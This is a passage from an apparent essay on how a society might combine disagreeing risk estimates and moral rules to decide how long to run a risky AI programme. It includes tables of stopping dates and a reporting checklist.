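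A society could break the tie by being cautious. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), society keeps a set of probabilities, each a weighted average of individual beliefs. If Ann and Bob's society keeps the whole range and judges the launch by the worst case, it uses 50% and refuses. In a large population, this rule could let one extreme pessimist set the risk estimate for everyone, unless society limits the weights.

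### How to average probabilities

Averaging people's probabilities, as the planner did for Ann and Bob, is called linear pooling. Geometric pooling instead multiplies the probabilities that n people give each possible outcome, takes the nth root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Ann's odds of catastrophe are 1 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 99, so the pooled odds are about 1 to 10 and the risk is 9.1%. The launch is then worth 2.64, and society goes ahead by a wider margin than with linear pooling.

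Geometric pooling has the advantage over linear averaging that it gives the same result whether society pools people's estimates before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose a safety test produces a result that is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. Ann's estimate of the risk falls from 50% to 25% and Bob's from 1% to 0.3%, so their linear average is now 12.7%. If society had averaged their estimates before the test, it would have started at 25.5% and updated to 10.2%. Geometric pooling gives 3.2% in either order.

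The main weakness of geometric pooling is that one person's estimate of zero can make the pooled probability zero. If Bob thinks catastrophe is impossible and Ann thinks it is 99% likely, the geometric pool is zero, while the linear average is 49.5%. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave answers from 0% to 100%, so geometric pooling would not work on their answers unless someone first changed the extreme ones.

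The geometric result can also depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. Take three people who all have Carla's v of 6 and expect 10% growth, but put the hazard rate at 0.5%, 1% and 4%. Their chances of surviving 40 years of AI are 82%, 67% and 20%. If we pool only their probabilities of surviving or not surviving those 40 years, the geometric result is a 57% chance of survival. If we pool their probabilities for every possible time of catastrophe, it is 48%. The linear average is 56% in both cases.

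Since T = 1/δ − v/g, the three people want 140, 40 and 0 years of AI. Different ways of combining their views lead to different dates.

| Method | Stopping date |
|---|---|
| Average of the three ideal dates | 60 years |
| Median of the three ideal dates | 40 years |
| Geometric mean of the hazard rates (1.26%) | 19 years |
| Linear pooling of the survival curves | 0 years |
| Geometric pooling over the time of catastrophe | 0 years |

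Linear pooling starts with the average hazard rate of 1.83% a year. With a v of 6, the expected loss in the first year is 0.11, slightly more than the 0.10 that growth adds. The pooled hazard falls over time, because survival is evidence for the lower estimates, but not fast enough to make a later stopping date worthwhile. At 40 years, the pooled expected utility is 5.6, compared with 6 if AI never starts.

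Again, the median doesn't reflect how much each person has at stake. By their own estimates, the two people who estimate lower hazard rates would gain 2.2 and 0.7 from 40 years of AI, but the pessimist would lose 4.0. The pessimist also has the same influence on the median whether they are right or wildly wrong.

### Letting people keep their own beliefs

Society could instead calculate each person's expected utility from that person's own beliefs and add the results. For Ann and Bob, the total is 0.95 + 0.995 = 1.945, which is less than 2, so society refuses the launch. This method respects unanimous preferences whatever positive weights people have. For the three people with the same v, it is equivalent to averaging their survival curves, so it also gives zero years.

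Under this method, society has no single view of the risk. The method would count the loan between Ann and Bob as a gain for both, although at least one of them must be wrong about the risk. It could also favour plans that give Ann more today and Bob more in the future, only because Bob is more confident that catastrophe won't happen. If Bob is optimistic because of a company's advertising, society would be basing policy on that advertising.

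There is still a good case for it when nobody knows the probability. A planner who launches the system can't justify the decision to Ann by her own beliefs or to Bob by his. The average of 25.5% contains no evidence beyond what went into their two estimates. If they disagreed about the strength of a bridge, an engineer could test it and show one of them to be wrong. No comparable test exists for the risk of extinction, and forecasters have no record of predicting extinctions.

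Respecting people's own beliefs means counting everyone's estimate, which also makes it harder for a planner to get a convenient answer by choosing whose estimates to use. A planner free to choose could use the researchers' median risk of 5% or the Harvard audience's 50.5%, and could describe either choice as deferring to informed people.

This argument is strongest when people have already shared their evidence and still disagree. In the example of the two safety tests, Ann and Bob would each want to know the other's result, and a planner who kept the results separate would be deferring to estimates based on incomplete evidence rather than to their informed judgment. Publishing the tests would let them revise their estimates. If both still refused the launch, the planner would need a much better reason to overrule them than an average of their beliefs.

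## Testing how far the answer depends on the rule

With the same growth and hazard rate, the best date for the five people ranges from an immediate halt to 70 years, depending on the rule. The table lists the main results, and its last column shows how much of the five people's total expected utility is lost at each date compared with the utilitarian date.

| Rule | Whose v counts | Date | Total risk | Utility lost |
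|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post priority, square root | Mostly the worse off, with a lower threshold | 0 years | 0% | 5.5% |
| Willingness to pay, Elif rich | Mostly Elif's | 12 years | 11% | 1.8% |
| Utilitarian | Everyone's equally | 30 years | 26% | none |
| Ex ante priority, square root | Mostly the worse off | 35 years | 30% | 0.1% |
| Relative utilitarian, catastrophe to 70 years | Mostly those with a low v | 37 years | 31% | 0.2% |
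| Nash | Mostly the worse off | 39 years | 32% | 0.4% |
| Median voter | Carla's alone | 40 years | 33% | 0.5% |
| Utilitarian, being alive today counts equally | Mostly those with a low v | 45 years | 36% | 1.0% |
| Willingness to pay, Ana rich | Mostly Ana's | 45 years | 36% | 1.0% |
| Ex ante maximin | Ana's alone | 70 years | 50% | 6.2% |

Under all these rules, society halts AI when a weighted average of people's current values of v reaches a threshold. Each person's v rises by 0.1 a year as people get richer. The threshold is g/δ, or 10, for every rule except ex post priority, so only the weights differ among the others. No choice of weights can produce a date outside the range of the five ideal dates. If everyone had a v of 6, society would halt AI after 40 years under every rule with a threshold of 10.

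The ex post square-root rule lowers the threshold to 5, as does squaring the survival probability. A lower threshold can stop a programme that everyone wants, which changing the weights can't do.

### Curvature and hazard

The next table varies the assumptions for four of the rules, with growth still at 10% a year. The total risk is in brackets.

| Relative risk aversion | Hazard rate | Utilitarian | Ex ante, square root | Median voter | Maximin |
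|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 0.5% | 130 years (48%) | 133 years (49%) | 140 years (50%) | 170 years (57%) |
| 1 (log utility) | 1% | 30 years (26%) | 35 years (30%) | 40 years (33%) | 70 years (50%) |
| 1 (log utility) | 2% | 0 years | 0 years | 0 years | 20 years (33%) |
| 2 | 0.5% | 9.7 years (5%) | 10.6 years (5%) | 11 years (5%) | 16.6 years (8%) |
| 2 | 1% | 3.2 years (3%) | 4.1 years (4%) | 4.5 years (4%) | 10.1 years (10%) |

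With relative risk aversion of 2 and a hazard rate of 1%, the five ideal dates fall to about 10, 6, 4.5, 2 and 0 years. The utilitarian date and the median voter's date then differ by little more than a year. Under log utility, halving the hazard rate delays both dates by 100 years, and doubling it brings both to zero.

The rule matters more when the hazard rate is close to the highest level at which society would start running AI at all. With log utility, that limit is 1.43% a year for the utilitarian rule and 1.67% for the median voter. At 1.5%, a utilitarian society never starts, while a majority would run AI for about seven years. But the gap between these limits is much smaller than the disagreement about the hazard itself. Gan cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap the existential risk that each leading company may create at, for example, 1% a month, or about 12% a year.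 Starting at that hazard would be justified only if growth exceeded 84% a year under the utilitarian rule, 72% for the median voter and 36% for Ana.

The inputs therefore matter far more than the choice between the utilitarian, ex ante square-root and median-voter rules. The choice of rule can matter more than the inputs if maximin or ex post priority is also an option, or if a few people have an extremely high v, as in the earlier group of thirteen moderate people and one very cautious one.

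### The cost of using another rule

Choosing the median voter's 40 years instead of 30 lowers total expected utility by only about 0.5%, although the risk rises from 26% to 33%. The ten extra years multiply the chance of survival by 0.905 and the survivors' total utility by 1.10, so they multiply total expected utility by 0.995.

This happens near any smooth peak, because the best date is the point where one more year's benefit equals its cost. If society misses the utilitarian date by ΔT years and we write x for δ · ΔT, it keeps a share

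(1 + x) · exp(−x)

of the best possible total. For small x, the loss is about x²/2, so missing the date by twice as many years costs about four times as much. *Flat Earth Economics* (2006) argues that many economic decisions have similarly flat peaks, which leave room to consider things that the calculation omits. A society could use that room to stop somewhat earlier for Elif's sake.

A loss of 0.5% can still be serious. AI adds only 2.04 to the five people's total at the utilitarian date, and moving to 40 years gives up 8% of that gain. In a world of 8 billion people, an extra 0.5% chance of catastrophe means 40 million expected deaths.

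Applying the utilitarian rule to wrong assumptions usually causes a much larger loss than choosing another rule, as the table shows.

| What goes wrong | Chosen date | Utilitarian date | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society follows the median voter | 40 years | 30 years | 0.5% |
| Society follows maximin | 70 years | 30 years | 6% |
| The hazard rate is 2%, not 1% | 30 years | 0 years | 22% |
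| The hazard rate is 0.5%, not 1% | 30 years | 130 years | 18% |
| Relative risk aversion is 2, not 1 | 30 years | 3.2 years | 16% |
| Relative risk aversion is 1, not 2 | 3.2 years | 30 years | 4% |

Better evidence about the inputs can therefore reduce losses substantially. In Gan's scenario, the loss to customers falls from 13% to 4.1% if the regulator knows that safety research is as productive as expected and doesn't have to allow for it being much less productive.

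### Future people and longer lives

So far, only the five people's own utility has counted. Suppose society also gives their survival a fixed value of S units on behalf of people who would live later. The utilitarian date becomes 30 − 2S years, which reaches zero when S is 15, less than half of the 35 units that the five people's own lives are worth today.

The calculation assumes that the later people would be equally well off with or without the AI programme, perhaps because the same growth would happen eventually. The result is very different if they share the programme's gains. If the 15 units represent two people with a utility of 7.5 each, whose consumption grows like everyone else's, the utilitarian date is 29 years. An analyst who includes future generations therefore has to specify how AI would affect their lives as well as how many of them there would be.

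A majority vote stays at 40 years unless the voters themselves care about later generations. If each of the five voters added 3 units to their own v for that reason, the result would fall to 10 years.

Counting people not yet born also changes how much a lasting reduction in risk is worth. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), society discounts the future at the individual death rate plus the extinction risk, minus the birth rate. If all three are 1% a year, one person's expected future is worth about 50 years of present utility, because either their own death or extinction can end it. For the whole population, births replace deaths, so the future is worth about 100 years per person. Halving the extinction risk raises the individual's figure by a third but doubles society's.

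Longer lives make a gamble on AI more attractive, which is the opposite of the effect of a fixed stake in survival. The table shows the highest one-time risk that Jones's planner would accept for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%.

| Relative risk aversion | No change in the death rate | AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Without the mortality gains, the highest figure is 18 times the lowest, but with them it is only about twice as high.

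Differences in v also matter less if AI lengthens lives. If AI doubled only consumption, Ana would accept a risk of up to 18.8% and Elif up to 5.1%. If it also doubled the length of everyone's remaining life, and every year counted equally, their limits would be 59% and 53%, and the choice between their preferences would hardly affect the decision.

Age would become a much larger source of disagreement. In exchange for 40 more years of life, a person with 8 years left would accept a risk of up to 83%, while a person with 60 years left would accept at most 40%. These limits fall if later years are worth less. Bostrom considers the view that years after about age 70 add little to a life. On this view, society should launch superintelligence significantly later, since old people gain less from it and young people may lose the earlier, more valuable years. Bostrom rejects the view, partly because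 many old people value staying alive highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

### Deciding without knowing which rule is right

A government may have to choose a date before it has settled on a rule. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) show in *Moral Uncertainty* that following the rule it considers most likely to be right can work badly. Suppose an analyst gives utilitarianism a 2% chance of being right and gives 1% to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. The analyst would then follow utilitarianism, the single most likely rule, despite being 98% sure that the worse off deserve priority.

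MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, where the choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The analyst scores each option under each rule, multiplies each score by the probability that the rule is right, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. This method accounts for how much is at stake under each rule, but it requires a common scale for rules that measure different things.

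For example, suppose the analyst gives the utilitarian rule and the ex post square-root rule equal chances of being right. If both rules score never starting as 1 and certain catastrophe as 0, the best date is 8 years. If each rule instead scores its best date between 0 and 70 years as 1 and its worst as 0, the best date is 22 years. Comparing scores between rules raises the same problem as comparing utilities between people, except that no survey could help. MacAskill and colleagues argue that some comparisons between rules are meaningful, and propose equalising the variance of the scores where they are not. As with the five people's utilities, the variance depends on which dates are included.

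Expected choiceworthiness can also give extreme views too much influence, a problem known as fanaticism. If one view assigns humanity's future a fixed value of 15,000 units, a 0.1% chance that it is right adds 15 expected units to the utilitarian sum and brings the date to zero. MacAskill and colleagues reply that small chances of enormous gains or losses cause the same difficulty when the uncertainty is about facts, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution there either. This is a fair answer to the charge that only their method has this flaw, but it doesn't help a government decide how much weight to give a view with a 0.1% chance of being right.

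*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability of being right. The delegates bargain and then vote as if a lottery would choose the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually wins, but voting as if there were a lottery gives even a large majority a reason to compromise with a small minority.

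Suppose half the delegates represent the utilitarian rule and half the ex post square-root rule. If they failed to agree, they would expect an even chance of 30 years or none. Both sides would prefer any date from 9 to 17 years to this lottery. The parliament can therefore find a compromise without putting the two rules on one scale, although this doesn't settle which of these dates to choose.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a moral parliament can produce cycles, as the five people's votes did on plans that combined a date with payments. The outcome also depends on how many decisions the delegates consider together. If they vote on each issue separately, they can't trade a concession on AI for one on something else, but a single bargain over every future decision would be impossibly complicated. There is also no agreement on the best voting rule, so the analyst has to choose one.

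In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss the attractive idea of dividing donations among charities in proportion to one's confidence in the theories that recommend them. A government could divide a safety budget this way, but it can't give each rule its own stopping date.

A simpler approach is to look for dates that are acceptable under several rules. Suppose a date is acceptable under a rule if its result is within 1% of the best that rule allows, using Carla's expected utility for the median voter. Any date from 32 to 44 years is then acceptable for the median voter and under the utilitarian rule, both on the scale where consumption counts equally and on the scale where being alive counts equally. No date is acceptable under every rule, because the ex post square-root rule allows only about the first four years and maximin allows nothing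 before year 57. With a limit of 5%, dates from 16 to 17 years are acceptable under every rule except maximin.

The approach is useful when the plausible rules are already close to each other. Its weakness is that whoever chooses the list of rules and the acceptable loss can largely determine the result. Some dates may also be reasonable despite being slightly wrong under every plausible rule, because they are not seriously wrong under any of them.

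### What to report with an acceptable risk

An analyst who claims that society should accept a certain risk of catastrophe should also report:

- the gain that people receive in return, and whether the risk is annual, cumulative or one-off;
- the rule, the scale for comparing people's utilities, and the weight given to each person;
- the distribution of v, including its mean, median and extremes, and the treatment of people who refuse every risk;
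- the assumed hazard rate, growth rate, relative risk aversion and change in life expectancy, with the source of each and the results for other plausible values;
- whose estimates of the danger went into the calculation, and how the analyst combined them;
- whether future people count, and whether they share the gains;
- the result under at least one other rule, and what each group would gain or lose;
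- whether the policy caps the risk or fixes the date, since with a fixed date the risk will be higher than planned if safety research disappoints.
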